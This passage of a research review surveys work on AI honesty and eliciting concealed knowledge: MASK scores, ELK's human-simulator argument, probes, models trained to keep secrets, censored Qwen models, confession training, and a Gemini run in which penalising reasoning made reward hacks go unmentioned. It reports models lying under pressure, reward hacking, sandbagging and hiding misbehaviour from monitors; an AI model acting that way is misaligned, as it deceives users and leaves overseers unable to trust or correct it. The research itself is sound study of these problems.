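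### Do larger models lie more, or do smaller ones have less to lie about?

The −59.9% is less alarming than it looks, because a model that has no belief can't lie. The full results for Qwen 2.5, a family of models from one developer, make this visible. In the table, "neither" covers evasions and missing beliefs, and the last column is calculated from the two before it:

| Parameters | Accuracy | Neither | Lied | Honest | Lies as a share of lied + honest |
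|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 20.8% | 68.7% | 15.4% | 15.9% | 49% |
| 1.5 billion | 28.8% | 47.4% | 26.9% | 25.7% | 51% |
| 3 billion | 46.8% | 35.5% | 33.8% | 30.7% | 52% |
| 7 billion | 51.6% | 32.1% | 39.0% | 28.9% | 57% |
| 14 billion | 64.4% | 25.8% | 47.7% | 26.5% | 64% |
| 32 billion | 63.7% | 27.4% | 43.9% | 28.7% | 60% |
| 72 billion | 66.0% | 27.6% | 49.2% | 23.2% | 68% |

The smallest model has an honesty score of 84.6%, far above the largest model's 50.8%, but it was explicitly honest less often. It scores well because it rarely both has a belief and takes a side. Among the examples where a model did both, the larger models still lied more, though the difference is much smaller. Even that trend may be exaggerated, because a model that answered yes-or-no questions at random would contradict its own belief about half the time, and the smallest models are close to that.

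Ren and colleagues ran a similar check across all the families. When they removed examples where a model had no belief, the negative correlation weakened. On a stricter measure, which counts a model as lying if it lies in any of ten attempts, the correlation disappeared. This evidence supports the claim that scale doesn't make models more honest. In a forum post about the paper, Ren and colleagues write that they are confident of that claim, but not that models become less honest with scale.

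Developers' choices seem to matter more than size. Four models in the study had almost the same accuracy, between 78.6% and 82.2%, but lied at very different rates. By the measure in the last column of the table, Claude 3.7 Sonnet lied 36% of the time, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 55%, GPT-4o 67% and Gemini 2.0 Flash 70%. Ren and colleagues also had models choose between outcomes such as returning a lost wallet and falsifying a financial report, and worked out how strongly each model's choices favored honesty. Models whose choices favored it more tended to lie less.

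### A steering method that reduced lying

If honesty and accuracy can come apart, a method that changes hidden states might improve one without the other. Ren and colleagues tried this on two small models from 2023, Llama-2-7B and Llama-2-13B, with a technique called LoRRA (low-rank representation adaptation). It takes each training text x and runs it through the model twice more, once with an instruction to be honest (x⁺) and once with an instruction to be dishonest (x⁻). The difference between the hidden states h at a given layer gives a direction, and adding some of it to the ordinary hidden state gives a target:

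target = h(x) + α [h(x⁺) − h(x⁻)]

LoRRA then trains a small set of extra weights in earlier layers so that the model's hidden states move closer to the target. This changes the model permanently, so it needs no intervention while it generates text.

The researchers compared this with simply adding an instruction to be honest and truthful to the start of the prompt. The table shows the change in honesty score, in percentage points:

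| Model | Lied originally | Change with LoRRA | Change with an honesty instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 21.5% | +6.6 | +12.2 |
| Llama-2-13B | 24.7% | +13.1 | +8.8 |

If the gains are measured from the lie rates in the paper's full results, LoRRA removed a little under a third of the smaller model's lies and about half of the larger one's. This matters for the dispute over internal-state methods because the score compares the model's statements with its own beliefs, so getting more facts right would not by itself have raised it. Most of the earlier experiments derived their probes and steering directions from labelled right and wrong answers, so better answers were to be expected. LoRRA's direction came from the contrast between honest and dishonest instructions, which requires no answer key.

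This evidence is still limited. The two models are old and weak, scoring 33.6% and 40.1% for accuracy on the benchmark, and a one-sentence instruction worked better than LoRRA on one of them. The reported gains are also in overall honesty score, which rises when a model becomes more evasive or its beliefs become less consistent. To show that steering made the models franker, researchers would need the share of explicitly honest answers before and after steering, along with the accuracy of the models' beliefs. Researchers testing any method for recovering unstated answers could report the same numbers.

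### MASK scores since then

Scores have risen a lot since the original study. The top scores on Scale Labs' *MASK* leaderboard, which uses 500 private examples, are about 96%. Capability still doesn't predict scores well. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 95.3% with reasoning turned on, while Claude Opus 4, a larger model of the same generation, scored 87.9%. Gemini 2.5 Pro, also among the leading models of 2025, scored only 55.9%.

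The leaderboard also includes a few comparisons within one model, which are more informative than correlations across many. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 82.1% with reasoning and 72.3% without. Reasoning helps models recall facts, so in this case a method developed to increase capability was accompanied by more honesty. This fits the earlier finding that models tend to choose honesty more often when they reason first. But more reasoning did not raise the score of OpenAI's o3-mini, which was 49.7%, 48.9% and 46.8% at the low, medium and high settings, with margins of error larger than most of the differences.

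In April 2026, Anthropic tested Claude Mythos Preview, then its most capable model, on the public MASK examples. Its honesty rate was the same as that of Claude Haiku 4.5, a much smaller model, and slightly higher than those of Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a web page with values read off Anthropic's charts, the rates were 95.4% for Mythos Preview, 90.3% for Opus 4.6 and 89.1% for Sonnet 4.6.

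A second test in the same system card gave a different result. The researchers invented concepts and asked models first whether each one exists, then how people typically apply it. A model that denies the concept exists but explains how to apply it is contradicting itself to suit the user, and Anthropic counts this as dishonest. Like MASK, the test compares a model's statement with its own answer to a direct question. Mythos Preview was honest 80.0% of the time and Haiku 4.5 only 56.7%, according to the same web page. The two models had tied under pressure to lie, but here the only pressure was a user's mistaken assumption, so whether the more capable model is more honest depends on the kind of dishonesty.

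The same thing happened within one later release. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 was less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models. It more often followed instructions to assert something it knew was false, if it judged the falsehood fairly harmless. But in simulated conversations and tasks, it was somewhat more honest than its predecessors and less likely to claim it had finished a task when it hadn't.

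xAI's figures show how much depends on the marking. The company's rule for releasing a model was a dishonesty rate below 50% on MASK. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a post from the site AI Lab Watch, notes that xAI then released Grok Code Fast 1 with a rate of 71.9%, on the grounds that few people would use a coding model as a general assistant. For the later Grok 4.1, xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) reports that training the model to be honest reduced deception. By 2026, xAI was reporting rates of 0.67% for Grok 4.5 and 1.90% for Grok 4.6, but on its own "rectified" version of the test, which doesn't count a false statement as a lie when the model is obviously playing a role. The fall from 71.9% to under 2% therefore combines a change in the models with a change in the rules.

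There is a reasonable case for xAI's change. According to Scale Labs, 15% to 25% of the pressure prompts in most categories, and about half in the disinformation category, directly ask the model to take a position that contradicts its beliefs. A model that complies may be playing a role, much like an actor who speaks a false line without lying to the audience. But someone could still use a false press release to deceive others, even if the model wrote it in a role, and the original benchmark avoids obvious fiction for this reason. Without scores for the same model under both rules, nobody can tell how much of the improvement is real and how much comes from the rule change.

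### When the neutral answer is also false

If Gemma named BMW as the maker of the Volvo bus both when asked neutrally and when under pressure, MASK would count the answer as an honest mistake. A probe that got it to say "Volvo" in both situations would raise its accuracy and leave its honesty score unchanged. By this measure, repairing a recall failure is only a capability gain.

Treating a model's neutral answer as its belief works less well when the model lies without being pressured. If Qwen3 gave the official line on Uyghur traditions every time, a test built like MASK would treat that line as Qwen3's belief and count the same statement under pressure as honest. If Qwen3 described the restrictions in one of the three neutral answers, the test would find no belief and still wouldn't count the statement under pressure as a lie.

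A partial success could even lower the model's honesty score. Suppose a method got Qwen3 to describe the restrictions when asked neutrally, but the model still denied them under pressure. Its belief would now be true and its statement false, so the test would record a lie where it had previously recorded honesty, even though the user would be better informed than before. AI Lab Watch makes a broader complaint, that MASK has almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment, meaning AI systems that pursue harmful aims of their own. A system hiding such an aim would have strong reason to give the same false answer to the neutral question as it gives under pressure.

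## Why might a method that recovers facts fail on a model that withholds them?

Comparing a model's statements with one another won't expose a lie that the model tells every time, so the fact has to come from the model's hidden states. Probes of those states can already find some facts that a model fails to recall, but they may not find facts that a model hides. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, gives the main reason for doubt, which is that a method can get every checkable question right and still report only what people would believe.

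### A diamond, a camera and two reporters

Christiano, Cotra and Xu imagined an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. The vault has so many sensors and moving parts that its owner can't follow what the system does with them, and can only watch the room through a camera. The system chooses its actions in three steps:

1. A predictor takes the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next.
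2. Another model, trained on people's ratings, scores how good the predicted footage looks.
3. The system searches through many sequences and carries out one that scores well.

A sequence that stops a thief scores well, but so does one that lets the thief swap the diamond for a convincing fake. To predict the footage correctly in the second case, the predictor has to infer that a fake will be on the pedestal. It therefore has the information its owner needs, but it outputs only the predicted footage.

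The obvious remedy is to add a reporter, an extra part of the network that uses the predictor's internal computations to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still in the room. Developers would train it on easy cases, where people are sure what happened, and hope that its answers stay honest in hard ones.

This training could produce two very different reporters. A *direct translator* takes what the predictor has worked out about the diamond and puts it into human terms. A *human simulator* takes only the footage and the actions, works out what a person would conclude from them, and gives that as its answer. Here is how each would answer when asked whether the diamond is still there:

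| What happens | What a person concludes from the footage | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays where it is | still there | yes | yes |
| A thief takes it and leaves the pedestal empty | gone | no | no |
| A thief takes it and holds a crumpled photo in front of the camera | gone | no | no |
| A thief takes it and leaves a perfect fake | still there | no | yes |

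People can label the first three cases with confidence, and both reporters get all of them right. The reporters disagree only about the perfect fake, where a human grader would mark the direct translator wrong. Adding a million more cases like the first three wouldn't help distinguish the reporters, because both would still answer correctly.

Bayes' rule gives the same conclusion. After a test, the odds that we have a direct translator rather than a human simulator are

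new odds = old odds × P(test result | translator) ÷ P(test result | simulator)

If both reporters are certain to get a perfect score, the fraction is 1 and the odds don't change. A high score rules out reporters that are bad at the task, but we can't use it to work out which of the two good ones we have.

Mistakes in the labels make this failure more likely. Suppose 10 of 1,000 training labels are wrong because the thief fooled the labellers. The direct translator matches 990 labels and the human simulator matches all 1,000, so training favours the simulator.

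### A proof about feedback

In June 2026, researchers put this argument into mathematical form using causal influence diagrams, which are maps of cause and effect that include facts about the world, an AI system's decision and the reward it receives. Let Y be the fact in question, D the system's answer and E what the evaluator thinks the answer is. The researchers use one diagram for the world as it is and another for the world as the system believes it to be. A system is truthful if D always equals Y, and honest if D is always the value of Y that the system considers most probable, given what it observes.

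An honest football referee can still fail to be truthful in two ways. One referee relies on linesmen who are right 99% of the time and repeats one of their rare wrong calls. Nobody in that position could have done better. Another has the right information but misjudges it, wrongly believing that the linesmen have taken bribes, and so overrules a correct call.

Greater capability cures the suspicious referee's kind of error. The researchers prove that if a system's observations are enough to settle Y, then above some level of capability its best guess is always correct. For such a system, honest answers and true answers are the same, so rewarding true answers would also reward honesty. But developers can only reward what the evaluator takes to be true:

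reward = 1 if D = E, and 0 otherwise

Suppose the evaluator makes mistakes during training that the system can predict. Every system that earns the highest possible reward then gives the evaluator's answer instead of its own on the questions the evaluator gets wrong, and is therefore dishonest.

Now suppose the evaluator makes no mistakes during training but would make some elsewhere. Throughout training E equals Y, so rewarding "D matches the truth" has the same effect as rewarding "D matches the evaluator". An honest system and one that imitates the evaluator both receive full reward, and they differ only on later questions. A training method that depends only on behaviour and doesn't favour either of two equally successful systems may therefore produce either one.

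The result about predictable mistakes also applies when the mistakes are deliberate. If Qwen3's developers consistently rewarded the official account of Xinjiang, then a model that fully maximised that reward would give the official account whatever else it had learned. The result about a perfect evaluator shows that honesty isn't guaranteed, but not how likely training is to produce an imitator.

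Both results depend on the simplifying assumptions that the system never misperceives its observations, that its answer affects only its reward, and that honesty means giving a single best guess without saying how confident it is. They also depend on the assumption that the system and its developers divide the world into the same variables, so that a question about the diamond has a clear meaning for both.

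Dropping the assumption about shared variables would make the problem harder. *ARC's first technical report*, a short post by the Alignment Research Center announcing the 2021 report, describes the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI system's model of the world and a person's. The vault's predictor might track what is at every point in space, with no single variable for the diamond's location. A direct translator would then have to search those points for the diamond before it could answer.

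### How training might favour the honest reporter

The assumption most open to challenge is that training has no preference between the two reporters. Real training finds some solutions more easily than others, and developers can add penalties to influence which one it finds. Christiano and colleagues went through several such penalties, looking for a way that each could fail:

| What developers penalise | Why this might favour the direct translator | How the human simulator could still win |
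|---|---|---|
| Complexity | It doesn't need a whole model of human reasoning | Translating from a huge, unfamiliar model of the world could be more complex still |
| Computing time | It can look up what the predictor has already worked out | Imitating human reasoning may be quick enough on the training cases |
| Relying on the predicted footage, which the predictor computes last | It can answer as soon as the predictor has located the diamond | A reporter may see early on that a person will never notice the theft |
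| Inconsistent answers across similar cases | Honest answers fit together without extra work | The simulator could learn to keep its story straight |

Christiano and his colleagues were looking for a method that would work however training shaped the system, so they rejected any method with even one plausible way to fail. Their counterexamples therefore don't measure how often a penalty would fail in practice. Christiano thought there was perhaps a 50% chance that a method meeting this standard exists, and a 25% chance of major progress within a year.

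Better evaluators would also help, since the proof depends on the evaluator being wrong somewhere. One idea in the 2021 report is to have a person operate the vault, try to fool the others and then label the result truthfully. This would catch a reporter that imitates an ordinary observer, but not one that imitates the best human reasoning. AI assistants could teach people more, but training a network may be a much more efficient way to learn about the world than doing science that people can follow, in which case the predictor could keep knowing more than its evaluators.

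*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) describes a method that trains a language model under many levels of oversight, from poor to good, and conditions it on the level that applies. When using the model, developers ask for the behaviour suited to an ideal evaluator, which might draw out knowledge that no real evaluator could check. But the training data include no ideal evaluator, so the model has to extrapolate, and it could also fit the data by imitating a slightly better human.

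The proof covers only methods that judge behaviour, so a more direct way around it is to look inside the system. Researchers have done this in one easy case. They trained a classifier on top of a tiny language model, using examples in which gender and profession always matched the same label. They wanted it to learn profession, but on examples that separated the two, it was only 62% accurate for profession and 87% accurate for gender. They then examined the 67 internal features that most affected its decisions, judged that 55 of them concerned gender, and switched those off. Accuracy for profession rose to 89%, although the researchers had used no labelled examples in which gender and profession differed.

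That worked because a person can easily recognise a feature that responds to female pronouns. Separating a feature for "true" from one for "true according to well-informed people" would be much harder, because the two respond to almost the same sentences.

### What a probe can learn from an answer key

A probe trained on labels is also a reporter, so it has the same problem even though it reads hidden states. Its training rewards only agreement with the labels. If two directions in the hidden states fit the labels equally well, the labels provide no basis for choosing between them.

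A linear probe's simplicity partly protects it from learning to predict human opinion instead of the model's own verdict. The probe only adds up weighted numbers, so it can't compute what a person would conclude from some footage. If the model represents its verdict in a simple form and has no simple representation of human opinion, the probe can only find the verdict.

As Farquhar and colleagues argued, language models probably represent what people believe. The vault's human simulator had to reason at length, which a penalty on complexity might discourage. Inside a language model, much of that reasoning may already have happened by the time the probe reads the hidden states. Human judgement would then be another direction in those states, no more complex than the direction for truth.

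Well-chosen questions can rule out some of these alternatives. TruthfulQA consists of questions about common misconceptions, so a probe that had learned what most people believe would score badly. But the benchmark can't rule out a probe that had learned what a careful fact-checker would conclude, which would score very well because careful people wrote the answer key.

The bus question rules out even less. Someone who has never heard of the B58 would probably guess that Volvo makes the Volvo B58, so a probe that prefers "Volvo" to "BMW" could be detecting what sounds plausible. Burns and colleagues and later teams have also used questions whose answers are harder to guess, but people knew those answers too, so a probe could still be detecting what the fact-checker would conclude. That hardly matters for improving a quiz score. But if a coding model hid a security flaw that no reviewer could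 find, a probe for the fact-checker's conclusion would rate the code as safe.

There is some evidence that models keep truth and human opinion apart. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) compared a probe trained on true and false statements with a probe for what people of a given era believed. The two directions were nearly at right angles, so the probes picked up different properties. But beliefs from another era that we now know to be false are a fairly easy case. Separating the truth from the best judgement of people today would be harder. The paper also warns that truth probes may track how coherent or likely a statement is instead of whether the model believes it. *Two challenges for ELK*, an essay on the 2021 report, likewise argues that a system's beliefs are hard to distinguish from its other representations.

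### Why a hidden fact might take a different form

A probe trained on ordinary answers may fail when the model withholds something, even if the probe has learned to detect what the model itself represents as true. It relies on the model representing truth the same way whether or not the model is being honest.

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*, Mallen and Belrose (2023) describe the possibilities, then test them on models they trained to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appears in the prompt. If knowledge is *context-independent*, the correct answer remains readable even when the model gives Bob's wrong one. If it is *context-dependent*, the correct answer may be dormant whenever Bob is present, or the model may have a single direction that represents what the current character would call true. A probe that learned that direction would work perfectly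 on honest answers but repeat Bob's errors.

Their results mostly favoured context-independent knowledge. Probes trained only on easy questions with truthful answers reached an average AUC of 0.72 on hard questions with Bob present, compared with 0.59 for the models' own outputs. The realistic ceiling was about 0.80, the models' own score on hard questions when answering truthfully. Probes on the middle layers were the most reliable, while those on later layers sometimes followed the false output. A researcher who chose a layer only by its accuracy on honest answers could easily pick one whose probe follows the false output.

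These models made errors on cue and weren't trying to defeat a probe. A model under pressure to hide a fact might also change how it represents the fact. If developers train a model until a probe finds no sign of deception, the model may have stopped deceiving, or it may now represent the deception in a way that the probe misses. Training would reward both outcomes equally, just as it would reward the two reporters equally.

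A model might also know something without connecting it to language, a possibility Burns, whose contrast-consistent search looks for truth without labels, raised in December 2022. For example, a game-playing program can have a superhuman grasp of positions without being able to describe them in words. A model with this kind of knowledge might never work out whether a given English sentence is true, so a probe would have nothing to detect. This is less of a worry with trivia, which models learned from text.

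Withheld information may be easier for a probe to find than a half-remembered fact, because a system that plans around a secret has to represent it well enough to act on it. When Christiano and colleagues say that a predictor "knows" about a theft, they mean partly that it needs the information to predict the footage correctly. Gemma, by contrast, seems to make little use of whatever it has stored about the B58.

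### The case for expecting transfer

The best argument for studying today's knowledge gap is that it is a real case of internal information differing from output, and researchers know the correct answers. They would not know them for a system with a hidden aim. Gemma isn't trying to hide the answer "Volvo", so a method that can't recover it is unlikely to recover what another system is trying to hide. Experiments on recall can therefore rule out weak methods with little effort.

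Mallen and Belrose point out that a method no more accurate than existing checks still helps if it makes different mistakes. Suppose reviewers miss 20% of dangerous answers and a probe misses 40%. If their mistakes are independent, only 8% get past both. A probe that had learned to imitate the reviewers would miss the same answers they do and add very little.

Burns offered the most detailed plan for getting from today's experiments to more capable systems. Researchers would list the few truth-like features he expects a system to represent, then test them on questions that no person can answer. The feature for human opinion should be near 50%, because people don't know, while the feature for the system's own belief should strongly favor one answer. After identifying the belief feature, researchers could use it in cases like the vault, where people are confident and wrong.

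This is a clever way to get around the missing answer key. Burns estimated a 75–80% chance that future models will represent truth in a suitable form or be easy to modify so that they do. A commenter on his essay also thought this more likely than not, at least for models somewhat beyond human level. The commenter argued that the outcome depends on whether it is simpler to decode the truth from a model than to decode whatever answer earns the best score. If the truth is simpler to decode, ordinary labelled probes with a penalty on complexity should work too. Neither thought the 2022 experiments settled the question.

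Later unsupervised methods are more accurate. *Unsupervised Elicitation*, by Wen, Ankner, Burns and colleagues, describes a method that looks for labels that are logically consistent and that the model can easily predict from one another. The method matched training on human labels in tests of common misconceptions, maths and helpfulness, and a chat assistant trained with it outperformed a similar one trained with human supervision. These results show that people don't have to supply the labels. But the tests still cover questions that people can mark, so they can't establish that the method would favour truth over a consistent set of human beliefs.

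Burns's plan also relies on confidence being a sign of knowledge, but Canavan and colleagues found that it often isn't. They mixed proposed solutions to maths problems with political opinions that have no correct answer. A good method would give extreme scores to the maths and middling scores to the opinions. They measured the share of the variation in scores that came from the maths; about 50% would mean equal confidence in both. Every method without access to the correct labels stayed below 60%, including some that ranked the maths solutions well. A feature that gives extreme scores on questions beyond human knowledge could therefore be tracking something like political leaning instead of what the system believes.

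In a more hopeful result from the same study, Canavan and colleagues trained a probe only on simple statements about which of two numbers is larger, then used it to judge whether sequences of computer commands were malicious. On Llama 3.1 70B, it separated malicious commands from safe ones with an AUC of 0.87. No method trained on the commands themselves exceeded 0.75 when at least 99% of the training commands were safe, as they might be in real monitoring. A probe trained on easily checked facts was therefore useful for a security question, although its AUC was only 0.67 on the 8-billion-parameter version.

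In that experiment, the model was reading someone else's commands and had no reason to hide its verdict. Canavan and colleagues did not study models that interfere with the methods on purpose. Testing the methods on such models requires researchers to know what the model is hiding, and the surest way to know is to train it to keep a secret they chose.

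## Do these methods work on models trained to conceal what they know?

When researchers give a model a secret, they know the right answer and can count how often each method finds it. This avoids the main weakness of MASK, the benchmark by Ren and colleagues, which treats whatever a model says under neutral questioning as its belief. Researchers can also directly compare methods that read hidden states with methods that need only text. So far, text-only methods and ordinary fine-tuning have mostly performed best.

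### Guessing a model's secret

Cywiński and colleagues trained three kinds of model, including the one that gives advice suited to a woman while denying that it knows the user's gender. Another follows instructions written in Base64, a standard code that represents text as letters and digits.

| Model | What it knows | How it uses the secret | What an auditor has to guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| User Gender, built on Gemma 2 9B | the user's gender | gives advice that fits | male or female, in one guess |
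| Taboo, built on Gemma 2 9B | a word such as "gold" | gives hints about the word | the word, in one guess |
| Side Constraint, built on Llama 3.3 70B | a coded instruction, such as to reply in Polish | follows the instruction | the instruction, in five guesses |

All three models learned to deny the secret or refuse to answer when someone asks for it. The researchers checked that the models had learned the secret by giving them tasks that require it, such as choosing between two answers when the right one depends on the user's gender. The trained models did about as well as the original models did when told the secret.

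A smaller language model then served as the auditor, because the people overseeing an advanced system may have only weaker models to help them. The researchers gave it one exchange with the secret-keeping model, plus the output of the method they were testing. In the harder version of the test, the exchange began with a direct demand for the secret, and a refusal gave the auditor no useful information.

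The best methods were simple. One, prefilling, means writing the start of the model's reply, such as "My secret is:", and letting the model finish the sentence. Another has the model write the user's next message instead of its own. With either method, the auditor succeeded more than 90% of the time on the coded instruction and on the user's gender, which guessing would get right half the time.

Cywiński and colleagues also tried several ways of reading the hidden states. The logit lens takes a hidden state from a middle layer and converts it into token probabilities as if it came from the last layer. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that breaks a hidden state into many features, each of which ideally stands for one concept. So many features are active at once that the researchers ranked them:

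score = a × log(1 ÷ d)

Here, a is how strongly the feature responds to the chosen tokens, and d is the share of tokens in ordinary text on which it is active. If two features respond equally strongly, one active on 1 token in 10,000 scores four times as high as one active on 1 in 10.

These methods usually helped the auditor more than reading the exchange alone, but less than prefilling did. The same readings from the models before the secret training mostly didn't help, so the signal came from the secret. The methods did worse on direct demands because a model can refuse without computing the secret. Auditors should therefore read hidden states while the model is working on something that requires the secret.

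Almost no method worked on the Taboo model when the auditor asked for the word directly. Training had strongly suppressed one English token, and prefilling worked notably better when the researchers also asked for the word in another language. So the model had learned not to write "gold", which is much narrower than learning to keep a secret.

### Honesty training on unrelated subjects

*Evaluating Honesty and Lie Detection in AI Models*, a broader comparison published by Anthropic in November 2025, covered five settings in which models say things they believe to be false, including three with models that researchers had trained to lie. Again, simple approaches worked best. Fine-tuning on general examples of honesty raised the average honesty rate from 27% to 65%. Training a model to admit deception when asked about it raised the rate to 52%, even though the training examples were unrelated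 to the facts the model was lying about.

This gain differs from those on trivia tests. Examples of honesty on unrelated subjects can't teach a model the fact it is concealing, so the improvement must come from a greater tendency to state it. But the model is still dishonest in about a third of cases, and an auditor wouldn't know which ones.

The same study tested lie detection, which tries to flag the model's false answers without changing them. Asking the same model separately whether a statement was a lie gave an AUC between 0.82 and 0.88. A model trained to lie can therefore often recognise its own lies, at least when asked outside the conversation in which it told them.

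### Facts that a developer taught a model to censor

Researchers designed those secrets, which may make them easy to find. Casademunt and colleagues used censored Chinese models because their concealment wasn't built for an experiment. They generated 960 questions on 12 sensitive topics, kept the 100 that Qwen3-32B answered least accurately, and set ten aside for tuning their methods. For the other 90, they collected more than 1,500 facts from GPT-4.1-mini, an uncensored model of similar ability, and had another model verify each one. For a question about how people in China remember the Tiananmen Square protests, the facts include candles and the "Tank Man" image.

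They tested Qwen3-32B and a smaller model, Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking. Three methods raised honesty most reliably:

- Completing a document. The researchers dropped the special formatting that marks a chat and presented a transcript in which a "Chinese AI" evades the question and an "Unbiased AI" is about to reply. The model then writes the unbiased reply.
- Showing examples. They put 16 of the model's own correct answers to TruthfulQA questions in the prompt.
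- Fine-tuning on honesty data that had nothing to do with the censored topics.

Fine-tuning had the largest effect on the smaller model. It raised the share of facts the model revealed over ten answers per question from 26% to 73%, counting a fact only if the model stated it more often than it contradicted it. The fine-tuning data contained none of these facts, so the model must already have known them. No method stopped the false answers completely.

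Steering was not among the most reliable methods, even after the researchers tuned its strength and layer. Sparse autoencoders did no better. Most of the features they found responded only to particular words in the text, so they added little to what an auditor could already read.

The first two methods in the list also worked on DeepSeek-R1, MiniMax-M2.5 and Qwen3.5-397B, much stronger models whose honesty scores all started below 30 out of 100. The researchers didn't test steering or fine-tuning on these models because they were too large, so we can't tell from these results whether internal-state methods improve with scale.

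Some of the successful methods may have little to do with honesty. Filling the prompt with ordinary chat unrelated to truthfulness also made Qwen3 notably more honest, and so did fine-tuning on Alpaca, a standard set of instructions and replies. Casademunt and colleagues suspect that these methods work by disrupting the censorship, which may hold up poorly in long conversations or after further training. An auditor doesn't need to know why a method reveals a fact, but a developer who wants a model to tell the truth without such methods needs to know whether training has changed its willingness to lie or has only disrupted the censorship.

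### Does better recall expose censored facts?

Reasoning recovered most of the ordinary facts that GPT-5 had stored but couldn't state immediately. Casademunt and colleagues ran both Qwen3 models with reasoning on and off, and found no significant difference in their honesty. If withholding were just another obstacle to recall, reasoning should have helped them tell the truth about Xinjiang. The useful comparison is with Qwen3-32B, because the smaller model reasons even when told not to. This is one model and one kind of secret, but it is the most direct evidence available that a method can be very good at recovering forgotten facts and do little to recover withheld ones.

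Probes for lies transferred better. Casademunt and colleagues trained theirs on pairs that used the same statement, for example that the blue whale is the world's largest mammal, once after an instruction to be accurate and once after an instruction to give false information. Because the statement didn't change, the probe couldn't learn which facts are true, but it still separated truthful from untruthful answers about censored topics. The training data were somewhat related to the test, because the researchers chose the instructions' wording partly by how well the probe did on their ten tuning questions.

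Even so, the probe was no more accurate than asking the model. When the researchers showed Qwen3 its own answers as if another model had written them, and asked whether they were accurate, Qwen3 judged them almost as well as the uncensored GPT-4.1-mini did. The probe was less accurate than Qwen3's own judgements on the larger model and about as accurate on the smaller one. It takes less compute, since the model doesn't have to write out a judgement.

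How the question was asked mattered a lot. When the researchers instead asked the smaller model whether its own last response contained anything inaccurate or biased, it reported problems more often for truthful responses than for false ones. So the model could judge a statement, but apparently not when asked about it as its own response. Having the model write the user's side of the conversation also failed here. That method worked very well on two of the secrets that Cywiński and colleagues had implanted, but Qwen3-32B answered the question in the user's place, still with the censored account. A developer's censorship seems to be more deeply ingrained than a secret added in one round of fine-tuning.

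### Training a model to confess

If asking works well, developers might train models to answer such questions honestly. *Spilling the Beans* (2025) tested this by training a model on only 770 examples. In each, the model answers a factual question, wrongly about half the time, and then has to say whether its answer was true. After this training, the researchers gave the model a secret objective to pursue during a task and questioned it afterwards. Over several rounds of questions, they could tell almost perfectly whether it had a secret objective and what it was.

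This is the strongest case so far of training on ordinary facts carrying over to concealed aims, but the facts themselves were probably not what made it work. The effect nearly vanished when the researchers trained the model to give honest reports without first training it to give false answers. The original model already admitted such errors whenever asked, so that version of the training had no dishonesty to correct. A method that helps Gemma recall who makes the B58 may have the same problem, because Gemma wasn't being dishonest either.

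Chaurasia, Tan and Li found in 2026 that the training also caused models to make more factual mistakes on questions similar to those in the training data. The models would have scored lower on a quiz, even though they had become much more open about what they were doing.

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an early version of a similar method, built into the company's ordinary reinforcement learning. After answering, the model writes a report on whether it followed its instructions, and another model rewards the report for accuracy. The trained model admitted somewhat more of its bad behaviour, such as deliberately doing badly on a test, in new situations that tend to produce it.

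This gain probably did not come from greater honesty. The GPT-5 model that OpenAI started with already confessed to most of its misbehaviour, and the researchers found no intentional omissions when they reviewed its faulty confessions. The faults came from confusion or ambiguous cases. Confession training may therefore have made the reports more thorough, which is useful but closer to a gain in capability.

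A further experiment offers better evidence. OpenAI trained a model on a writing task that required a set number of words in each line, using a weak grader that the model learned to fool. The grader caught about half of the failures early on and fewer later, while the model came to confess nearly all of them. Rewarding the model for deceiving the grader evidently didn't teach it to deceive in its confessions. But the researchers didn't repeat the run without rewarding confessions, so the model might have confessed even without that reward.

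*Being honest in confessions is the path of least resistance*, a forum post, gives its reason for optimism in its title. A commenter replies that this is likely true today but doubts that it will last. They expect confession training to work while models are bad at predicting which false statements they can get away with. Once models are good at this, a confession that everything is fine will be as hard to check as the work itself, and training could favour the confession that satisfies the grader, much as it could favour the human simulator over the direct translator.

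### A penalty that made shortcuts silent

Rewarding or punishing what a model writes about its own behaviour can also make matters worse, as Google found by accident. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run in which a penalty for reward hacking (earning a high score without doing the task as intended) also applied to the model's written reasoning. The run did not contribute to any model Google released.

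Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the report's figures. Over the run, words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but signs of hacking in the solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of hacks that the model never mentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If we assume that hacking itself rose by the same 26%, then for every 1,000 hacks at the start, the numbers come out roughly like this:

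| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| All hacks | 1,000 | 1,260 |
| Mentioned in the reasoning | 888 | 801 |
| Not mentioned | 112 | 459 |

Mentions of hacking in the model's reasoning fell by more than half, but hacking itself increased, and silent hacks roughly quadrupled. In a comparable run where the penalty no longer covered the reasoning, the model kept mentioning hacks about as often as before, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop.

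The model may not have been hiding anything in the ordinary sense, since training could have removed certain phrases from its reasoning. A person reading that reasoning would see the same thing either way. Cheng adds that Gemini models are generally better than OpenAI's at controlling what they write in their reasoning, so the problem may vary between developers.

Methods that read hidden states should be most useful when a model misbehaves silently, because neither its answer nor its reasoning reveals the misbehaviour. *Telling FIBS* (2026) reports that probes catch deception that models don't put into words and detect sabotage effectively. This is the main evidence for these methods to weigh against the studies in which simpler methods performed better.

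Its test on politically censored questions is harder to interpret. A language model labels each answer truthful or deceptive after seeing only the question and the answer, so the labels show whether an answer is misleading but not whether the model that wrote it knew better. The test also excludes refusals, which are another way for a censored model to withhold facts.

### Is a trained lie a real lie?

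A model trained to say that the sky is green is lying only if it still believes that the sky is blue. It may instead have come to believe the new claim, as the models that Slocum and colleagues trained on false documents about cakes apparently did, or it may produce the sentence automatically. *Did you lie?*, a 2026 study by Cooney, Africa and Irving at the UK AI Security Institute, examined whether seven families of openly available test models held the beliefs they were supposed to be lying about. It found only limited evidence that most of them did. A lie detector that finds nothing in such a model may be correct.

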